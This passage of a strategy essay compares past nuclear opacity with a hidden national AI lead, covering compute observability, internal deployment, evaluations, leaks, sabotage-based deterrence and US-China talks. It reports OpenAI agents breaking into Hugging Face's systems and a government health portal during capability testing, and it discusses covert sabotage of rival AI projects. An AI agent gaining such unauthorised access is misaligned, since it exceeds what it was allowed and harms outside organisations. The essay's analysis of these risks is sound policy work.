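RFE/RL summarised Duelfer's finding as a strategy of "deliberate ambiguity" aimed mainly at Iran. Duelfer's own report gives several reasons to be less certain. Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin and one of his closest officials, told the investigators that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Senior Iraqis also saw Iran as a long-term danger rather than an immediate one in the years before the invasion. In a covering message published by the CIA (2004), Duelfer warned that Saddam had no reason to cooperate with his questioners except to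 shape his legacy. Saddam might well have preferred to present the ambiguity as a clever bluff rather than a muddle. Emptywheel's blog post *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) argues that the interrogator led him to the admission.

In *The Iraqi Perspectives Project*, an American military study based on captured documents and interviews, al-Majid gave a different account of the motive. He recalled a meeting at which Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove all doubt, because doing so might encourage Israel to attack. In both accounts Saddam left the doubt in place deliberately, but they differ on whom he wanted to frighten.

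*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) explains much of Iraq's behaviour without assuming a bluff. Iraq had lied to the inspectors, so each new disclosure exposed earlier lies and made the UN less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Saddam also could not fully control his officials. In August 1995 he ordered them to cooperate fully, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide. This account fits the public record better than a bluff does, since Iraq kept insisting that it had no weapons, which would have undercut a bluff. It does not rule out that Saddam saw some benefit in being disbelieved.

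### From doubt to invasion

By late 2002 Saddam wanted to remove the doubt, but his efforts made it worse. The Iraqi army received orders to clear away any remaining traces of the old programmes. American intelligence intercepted two Republican Guard commanders talking about removing the words "nerve agents" from their radio instructions. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented a conversation like this to the UN on 5 February 2003 as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. An army removing old traces would be about as likely to give such an order as one hiding new stocks. By the arithmetic used for Dimona, the intercept should therefore have changed American beliefs very little, but analysts interpreted it in light of ten years of Iraqi deceit.

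Many Iraqis were no better informed. Senior officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had the weapons. *The Iraqi Perspectives Project* mentions one senior official who thought they might exist because Western governments, citing the CIA, were so confident that they did.

American leaders thought Iraq met the condition for a preventive attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they believed that Iraqi weapons could do far more harm in future, and they were confident of winning a war. Their commanders expected that Iraq might use gas, but they gave their troops protective suits and went ahead. Saddam believed that fear of casualties would keep the Americans from invading, and he expected at most another bombing campaign.

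Scholars disagree about how much the weapons mattered to the decision to invade Iraq. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides these scholars into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. An essay at Duck of Minerva takes the first view, arguing that the main motive was to stop a suspected nuclear programme. If the hegemony school is right, doubt about the weapons did less to cause the war than to make it much easier to justify. Under either view, the doubt was not enough on its own, because it had existed for a decade without an invasion. Duelfer thought that Saddam might well have stayed in power if the September 2001 attacks had not happened.

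### The four states compared

| | Israel | Pakistan to 1998 | South Africa to 1993 | Iraq, 1991–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real capability | Devices from 1967, about 90 warheads now | Probably able to assemble bombs from the mid-to-late 1980s | Six weapons by the end of the 1980s | No significant stocks by the mid-1990s |
| Adversaries' belief | Uncertain in the 1960s, near-certain after 1986 | India knew of the programme early | Strong suspicion from 1977 | Widespread suspicion, near-certainty in Washington |
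| Protection by a patron | United States, especially since 1969 | United States until 1990 | None, though the plan was meant to obtain it | None, only diplomatic help from Russia and France |
| Ability to retaliate while under suspicion | None at first, substantial from the 1970s | Doubtful at first, probably some by 1990 | A few bombers in the 1980s | Conventional only |
| Outcome | Still undeclared | Tested and declared | Dismantled, then disclosed | Invaded |

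Being able to retaliate seems to have mattered more than having a patron. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) documents American officials' worries in those years that India might strike Pakistan's nuclear sites. Pakistan was under American protection then but probably could not have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. By the time it lost that protection in 1990, it probably could, and India did not attack. South Africa's case does not test this, because none of its neighbours was strong enough to attack it.

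Pakistan's experience also suggests that Israel would struggle to stay silent if Iran or another neighbour tested a bomb. The non-introduction pledge would no longer bind Israel, and its prime minister would face public pressure like that on Sharif in 1998.

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and these four differ in several ways. Iraq had neither nuclear weapons nor a patron, and it faced a superpower that had recently suffered the September 11 attacks, so it is unclear from its case which of these factors mattered most. Other states, such as India, would complicate the pattern further. India had no patron like Israel's, yet it kept its intentions vague for 24 years after its 1974 nuclear explosion, then tested in 1998 although Pakistan had not.

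## What rivals can observe of an undisclosed AI lead

Israel, Pakistan and South Africa each had physical objects to hide, first the plant that made the nuclear material and then the weapons. A state ahead in artificial intelligence would mainly be hiding software. Its rivals could photograph the building where the software runs and estimate how many chips are inside without knowing what the software can do.

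An AI lead is a state's advantage over its rivals in the AI systems that it, or firms under its jurisdiction, can use. The most capable systems are large models, programs whose abilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months.

A finished model is the easiest thing to hide, because the developer can just not release it. A developer could also hide a training method that gets a better model out of the same chips, or how much its models are speeding up its own research.

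### Models that stay inside the company

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to do more of this. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that could do their work might be worth more to a company if it used the model internally than if it sold access, which would also let competitors use it.

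There is only a little evidence about past practice. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and it finished a speech model called Voice Engine more than a year before making it public. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Outsiders know about these delays only because the companies or their staff later talked. The delays were probably not meant to mislead a foreign government, but they show that a company can have a new model for half a year without outsiders noticing.

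*Internal deployment*, the use of a model inside a company, also gives rivals very little to observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that it produces none of the signals that a launch does, and that most legal duties to disclose begin only when a company releases a system.

### Chips and power

The hardware is much easier to see. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists the largest site in November 2026 as the one at New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 is next, with about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

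Epoch's researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. If they know the type and number of chips, they estimate a site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the power each draws. Otherwise they often work from the cooling equipment visible outside, since a data centre, like a reactor, must shed a lot of heat. They think the true power is within a factor of 1.4 of their estimate about 80 per cent of the time. For New Carlisle that means roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so nobody can be sure from these estimates that it is larger than Colossus 2.

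The same methods work for observing China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a site in Inner Mongolia at about 170 megawatts, with computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, an American chip that analysts use as a common unit. A country's total is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers a public estimate for China and expresses hope that the American government secretly has a credible one.

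A rival that knows a reactor's power can estimate its plutonium output, and from that the number of bombs. Even with perfect figures for every data centre, it could not estimate AI capability in the same way, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or stand partly idle, and two companies that train on identical chips can get very different results.

Two hypothetical companies each have 100,000 chips, but one has found a method that gets the same result with a third of the computing. In effect it has 300,000 chips, though satellite photographs of the two sites look the same. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, matching the hidden method's threefold gain through construction would take about eleven months. A 1.4-fold error in the power estimate is small compared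 with that gain.

The method itself might have been developed on a much smaller cluster. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them.

A state could also try to hide its data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and adds that an owner could avoid the electricity grid by generating its own power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea. Other governments would have their best chance of noticing while ships were laying the power cables.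 Disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting it under the sea, though it might also be easier to find once it was running. But a state that wanted to hide a lead in software would not need a secret building, because it could train the model in a well-known data centre.

To find out what the chips were doing, a rival would need much closer access. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways for states to check that others are keeping an agreement on AI. Three depend on hardware:

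- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use, to check whether the owner's account of its computing adds up.

The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Much of the hardware does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Even if it were ready, the owner would have to let other states install it, and a state with an undisclosed lead has no reason to agree. Of the six, only spying clearly works without the owner's cooperation. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a weaker supplement. They consider only work that uses at least thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out the smaller projects where a new method might begin.

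### Test scores and outside evaluators

Once a company releases a model, anybody can measure it. A release is better evidence than a nuclear test in one way, because rivals can run the model themselves instead of interpreting a distant signal. However, it shows only the minimum the company can do, and the company may have had something better for months.

Outside evaluators can sometimes test a model that the public cannot use. The British government's AI Security Institute did this in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about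 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, which is what a foreign defence ministry would most want to know.

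The result also went out of date quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial system, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

The British testers were much better placed than the American scientists who visited Dimona, because Anthropic gave them the model itself and wanted them to see what it could do. But in both cases the owner chose what to show, and testing one model cannot rule out that its developer has a stronger one.

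Governments may also get early information that they keep from rivals. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the American government certain advanced models up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Early access gives the government a better idea of America's lead without directly revealing anything to China.

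### Staff, leaks and spies

The public first heard of Mythos on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. Unlike Vanunu's photographs, which were direct evidence of Israel's nuclear programme, the draft was only a company's description of its own product.

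Employees are a steadier source of information than accidents. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. This gives a rival good evidence that the two companies have stronger models than they sell, but poor evidence of how much stronger, because fear is not a measurement and worried employees may overrate a model.

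A secret state project would have fewer talkative employees, but it would still need many people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists researchers, data centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those who might disclose something, even if the state had selected them for discretion. Most of them could reveal only that a project existed. Far fewer might understand a training method or know how much faster research had become. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

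Espionage could do more damage here than it could at Dimona. Vanunu's photographs gave nobody a warhead, but a spy who copied a model's weights would have proof of the lead and, given enough chips to run it, a working model. Stix and colleagues list the theft of weights and training methods by foreign states among the dangers of internal deployment.

### Effects in the world

A rival might also notice a lead when somebody uses it, most likely in a cyberattack. But the cause might be hard to establish, as with the flash of September 1979. The victim of a very skilful attack may not be able to tell whether a hidden model, a released model or a large team of people was responsible.

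Nolan describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's product Claude Code in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including government agencies. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign and banned the accounts, which it could do because the group was its customer. A state running its own secret model on its own chips could not be detected this way. Investigators also learned nothing from the campaign about a Chinese lead, since the attackers were using an American product.

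In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A hidden capability can evidently be exposed without its owner choosing to use it. Nuclear weapons have no close equivalent, because states don't accidentally detonate them while assessing what they can do.

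Faster research would be the hardest advantage to recognise from its effects. It would show up mainly as better models arriving sooner, which a company could also achieve by buying more chips or hiring more people.

### Announcing a model and restricting its use

So far, the leading American companies have mostly disclosed what their strongest models can do, rather than staying opaque, and then limited who may use them.

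Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and reports that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the American government's request.

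OpenAI was even more open about its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own safety rules. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first model at that level and described an attack in which Astra took control of a computer after its browser opened a single file. OpenAI planned to release the model soon but to limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September but withheld it from the public for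 the time being.

The companies reveal what a model does but not how they trained it, the kind of partial disclosure Green and Long described for stealth aircraft. Impressive results attract customers and investors, so the companies have a commercial reason to publicize them, which also makes their claims less reliable. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous to release, some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, and OpenAI published the full model nine months later after the harms it feared had not appeared. The British test of Mythos Preview carries more weight than Anthropic's announcement because the institute that ran it had no product to sell.

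Governments can unintentionally confirm a capability. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Any foreign government that had doubted Anthropic's claims now knew that American officials took those claims seriously.

These cases cannot show that companies disclose everything, because they would not include a model that a company kept completely secret. The disclosures are also vaguer about how much AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "rapid progress in our internal research", which gives a rival very little basis for estimating the speedup. The companies would come close to Israeli opacity if they and their government declined to discuss unreleased models while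 everyone went on believing that the models existed. Reports like Mills's would then sustain that belief, as leaks about Dimona once did for Israel's weapons.

### How fast a lead ages

The best public measurements compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combined many tests into one score and, for each day, found the latest date on which the leading model had not been clearly better than that day's best open model. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

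Other measurements give longer gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch's four-month figure to nearly eight. Some of the difference may come from how the private tests are run, because testers often use open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse.

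All these figures count from the day a company releases a model, so they are little help in judging models it has not released. Epoch acknowledges that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and open models matched it four months after release, the company would have been ahead for ten months. If it never released the model, rivals could not study its answers and might take even longer to catch up. But rivals could also have unreleased models, which would make the true gap smaller than it looked. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but comparing open models with closed ones still gives only a rough idea of the gap between China and the United States.

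Even the longer estimates are short by nuclear standards. With some maintenance, a warhead that Israel built in the 1980s would still destroy a city, whatever its neighbours had built since. A model that led the world in April may be ordinary by the following spring, so a state would have to keep improving its models to stay ahead. Its rivals would also have to keep updating their evidence of that lead. Vanunu's photographs are still good evidence of the Israeli arsenal forty years later, while the British test of April 2026 needed an update within a month.

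## Whether a suspected AI lead would deter or provoke

Suppose a state has a large AI lead that its rivals suspect and its government will not discuss. The lead deters those rivals only if they believe that the state has the capability, would use it in response to a particular attack, and could do great harm with it. Egypt and Iraq could doubt whether Israel had a bomb or when it would use one, but they knew how destructive a nuclear explosion is. With AI, a rival might be unsure about all three.

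People who write about AI and deterrence usually model it on the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. They pay little attention to Israel's undeclared arsenal, so applying its history to AI is an inference.

### What the unspoken threat would be

An AI leader might be able to outgrow a rival's economy, disable its computer networks or defeat its armed forces.

Threatening to outgrow a rival's economy is a poor deterrent, because the economy of the country leading in AI would grow whether or not the rival attacked. The leader could threaten to cut off access to its models, but that is an ordinary trade sanction and would work better if announced.

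Disabling networks is a more plausible threat, because the leader could reserve it for retaliation. It is also easy to imagine, since most people have lived through a power cut. The damage would usually be far smaller than that of a nuclear weapon, but governments would be much more willing to cause it. Suppose an attacker stands to gain 10, thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader would respond this way, and would lose 50 if it did. The attacker is deterred once it is more than 40 per cent sure that the capability exists. That is far above the 2 per cent that was enough to deter an attack on a nuclear state's survival. But the threat of a network attack could deter a limited raid, which even certainty about a nuclear arsenal could not do in the earlier example.

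Defeating a rival's forces would do the most harm and is the hardest to picture. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Two Carnegie Endowment scholars take the opposite view in the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. They think a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons limits what even a very advanced rival can impose on it.

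Nobody can settle from the outside whether a suspected AI lead would deter or provoke. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, AI might find submarines from tiny temperature changes in the sea, but it could also run decoys that imitate them. Any decisive advantage might be short-lived and hard to measure at the time. So even a Chinese general who was certain of an American AI lead would not know how many of his missiles would survive an attack.

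The bomb was much easier to judge than AI is. As the Modern War Institute essay points out, everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, whereas a powerful AI might take years to change an economy or an army. A new AI system also leaves no fallout to collect, and even fallout did not settle the matter for everyone in 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from the air after the first Soviet test that year, but some senior officials in Washington still needed more proof.

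### The case for keeping a lead quiet

Staying silent about an AI lead helps protect the methods behind it. Green and Long advise hiding a capability that is unique and easy to counter, and a more efficient way of training models may be both. Even an announcement without details would help rivals, because they would learn that the result was possible and could stop wasting effort elsewhere.

Staying silent about a lead also avoids humiliating rivals publicly. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower had secret intelligence that made him less worried than the American public. Public alarm still pushed his government to spend much more on science and space, and to found NASA the following year. If an American president announced that the United States could shut down Chinese cities with AI, China's leaders would face similar pressure, whatever their intelligence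 services thought.

A third argument is that silence might slow the race. The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to tone down their claims about AI wonder weapons because such claims could intensify a nuclear competition with Russia and China. The advice is sensible, but following it would probably have only a modest effect. China can photograph the American data centres and use the models that companies release, so it has reason to race even if officials say nothing.

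### The case against

A rival that can't measure a lead may assume the worst, as American analysts did with Iraq before 2003. The heads of AI companies cause some of the alarm themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help build better ones. A foreign planner who reads this has good reason to treat even a small lead as dangerous.

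The threat would also be vague. Israel's enemies could guess that it would use the bomb to avoid destruction, but it is harder to guess what a state leading in AI would do and what would provoke it. That state might launch a network attack after a small provocation, or save it for a major war.

A sceptical rival might want proof, but a cyber weapon can lose its value once its owner has shown it. This is less of a problem for AI than for an ordinary cyber weapon, because a model like Claude Mythos Preview can presumably look for new flaws after the victims repair the first ones. But the rival would also learn where its defences were weak, and it might eventually have its own model to search for the remaining flaws.

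The United States would also find it hard to keep people from talking about an AI lead. Israel has a military censor and a single government organisation running its nuclear programme, whereas the leading American models belong to companies that need customers and investors. The American government can classify work it pays for, but courts rarely let it stop newspapers from printing what they find out. Some members of Congress already question officials about Israel's bomb, and they would probably be at least as curious about AI that American companies were building.

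Accidents are another source of disclosure. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. American officials could not have kept that quiet. China's government has much more control over its companies and newspapers, so it could probably maintain opacity more easily than the United States.

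### Before a lead can protect itself

Like Israel in the 1960s, an AI leader would go through a period when its rivals feared the AI it was about to build but it could not yet use that AI to defend itself.

If the leader is the United States or China, one large difference is that it already has nuclear weapons. A rival that fired missiles at one of its data centres would risk nuclear war even if the AI inside was weak. Secret sabotage, such as a cyberattack that ruins a training run, carries much less risk.

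The following invented figures illustrate when a rival would gain from a preventive attack. Sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project and an expected harm to the rival of 5 units. A missile strike has a 70 per cent chance and an expected harm of 200 units, mostly because it could start a nuclear war. The rival faces this harm even if its suspicion is wrong.

| What the rival would lose if the project succeeded | Suspicion that makes sabotage pay | Suspicion that makes a missile strike pay |
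|---|---|---|
| 200 (a serious setback) | Above 12.5% | No level |
| 1,000 (the end of its independence) | Above 2.5% | Above about 29% |

Sabotage is tempting in both rows. A missile strike makes sense only if the rival expects to lose nearly everything, and in that case the rival does not need to be very sure that the lead is real.

Better security does not necessarily make the leader safer. In the second row, a rival that is between about 29 and 39 per cent sure would rather use sabotage than missiles. If the leader made sabotage impossible, the same rival would find a missile strike worthwhile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile attacks and become dangerously unstable. However, a rival that expected only a serious setback would give up once sabotage stopped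 working.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to act on this reasoning. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting that rival become the only one to have it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

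Their prediction depends on several assumptions:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the others, perhaps even by overcoming their nuclear weapons.
2. A small lead could grow suddenly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.
3. Rivals would notice in time, largely through spying.
4. They could stop the project, because data centres are huge and difficult to bury, security at the companies is poor, and few suppliers make the best chips.
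5. The leader would rather slow down than risk a war.

Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually missile strikes. To make this standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments discuss what would trigger an attack, put data centres far from cities, and let each other verify what the centres are doing.

In MAIM, rivals deter the state with the lead. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a suspected bid for superintelligence would provoke attacks and do little to prevent them.

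### The RAND and IAPS criticisms

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubted that the threat of sabotage would work. They argued that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, while one that refuses loses it only if the sabotage succeeds, so it may as well carry on. They also worried that a rival with poor intelligence might attack too early. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that governments should tie the threat to especially risky steps, above all a recursion. A state could then comply by giving up only the most dangerous research, and keep most of its AI. This is a fairly good answer if rivals can tell a recursion from ordinary research, since a state would lose much less by complying than by being attacked.

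Whether states can judge a rival's progress is disputed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the strategy assumes. Wildeford and Delaney, who both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, make the same objection and several others in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a response. The damage from sabotage is also uncertain, because the victim can rebuild a data centre or train its models elsewhere. The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. In 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

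Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear retaliation is misleading, because sabotage would come before the rival had a weapon to use, so the saboteur would not need forces that could survive a first strike. They also think the threat of sabotage can work even if the victim could never prove who did it. Another critic, David Abecassis, suggested that a recursion might finish within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years.

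Defenders of vague red lines point out that nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be for the United States to answer with nuclear weapons, and that no rival has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had no good reason to attack it in peacetime. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* offers a better example. NATO has never specified when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft or drone that strayed across a border, and Russia is probably still more careful than it would be if nothing ever happened to those that strayed.

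Delaney also put numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as its rival:

| Claim | His probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

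Multiplying these estimates, which are one analyst's judgement, gives about 25 per cent. By his first two numbers, China would carry out damaging attacks about 42 per cent of the time. The United States would not back down in two-fifths of those cases, so there is about a 17 per cent chance of attacks followed by continued racing or war. On these numbers, a suspected lead would quite often provoke an attack without producing the stable standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

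Researchers at RAND have since proposed other ways to lower the danger. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and assurances, combined with resilience, to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience and want the United States to prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces, however the race turns out. A state that expects to survive a rival's success has less to gain from stopping the rival, so it moves from the second row of the earlier table towards the first. But neither side can be certain that its defences would work against systems that do not exist yet.

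### Hiding the programme or hiding the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja accept vagueness about when a state would attack, but they warn against secrecy about what it is building. They write that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation, and they want each side's projects to stay visible and vulnerable to the other.

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, which comes closest to an argument for AI opacity. The United States could protect its data centres, promise massive retaliation for sabotage, and make it hard for China to judge how far American AI had got. They call this risky but think it may be no riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. It would deter attacks partly because China would not know where to strike or what would happen if it did. However, the policy relies on an openly declared threat of retaliation, which the secrecy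 only supports, and Israel in the 1960s had no such threat to make.

A possible compromise is "constrained opacity", the term *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* uses for limited concealment inside a system of verification. For example, a state might keep its training methods secret but let inspectors confirm that it was not running a recursion. This would protect the methods while reassuring rivals about what they feared most. But most of the inspection equipment it depends on is not ready.

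### How an AI leader differs from Israel

Israel was a small state that wanted to avoid destruction, and its neighbours could stay safe from its bomb by not threatening its existence. Many hated the arsenal but could tolerate it. An AI leader, by contrast, may want military and economic superiority for its own sake. A rival could then behave peacefully and still expect to lose its independence, so the lead would give the rival no reason to hold back.

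Delaney considers whether the United States could promise not to use a decisive AI lead against China. He suggests it might train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once nobody could enforce it. Israel did not have this problem, because its bomb could destroy Arab cities but not occupy them, and never made Israel strong enough to ignore its neighbours or the superpowers.

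Israel also had a patron, the United States, which had enough influence over Israel to make silence worthwhile and enough elsewhere to limit the diplomatic damage. Neither the United States nor China has a patron. A smaller country with an AI lead, such as Britain, might make a similar arrangement with Washington, but the American government would probably want access to the AI in return.

An AI lead can disappear. Arab governments could not expect Israel's bomb to become obsolete, but a rival only months behind in AI may expect to catch up or steal the model. Delaney lists this as a reason why China might not attack. The prospect of catching up or stealing the model makes a lead less useful as a deterrent, but also less provocative. A rival that has fallen far behind, or thinks recursive self-improvement is about to start, has much less reason to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja say Russia, whose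 AI programme is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

### Could rivals strike a tacit bargain?

Rivals have sometimes tacitly agreed to keep quiet about something both knew. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had spy satellites and had stopped objecting to the other's. Their 1972 arms-control agreements protected these satellites under the name "national technical means", but the American government did not officially admit to having spy satellites until 1978. This worked because both countries had satellites and benefited from them. A weaker state would have much less reason to keep quiet about a rival's AI lead.

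The closest thing to a bargain on AI so far is the dialogue between the United States and China, which the American side calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start it in Beijing in May 2026, and Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that one purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When the two leaders met in Washington in September, they also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share.

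The channel could make an accidental war less likely. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. VOA quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks the channel would likely be used if an agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Such a rule would give each government better information about its own companies' models, and the other side would learn a little about them from every warning.

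According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Learning how the other side tests its models could help each government judge the other's public claims, though it would not reveal the test results.

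Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement may ease fears of an attack that nobody ordered, but it does not limit attacks that a president orders, and neither side can check the other's compliance.

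The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting also promised more cooperation on AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, and the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days earlier. VOA quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

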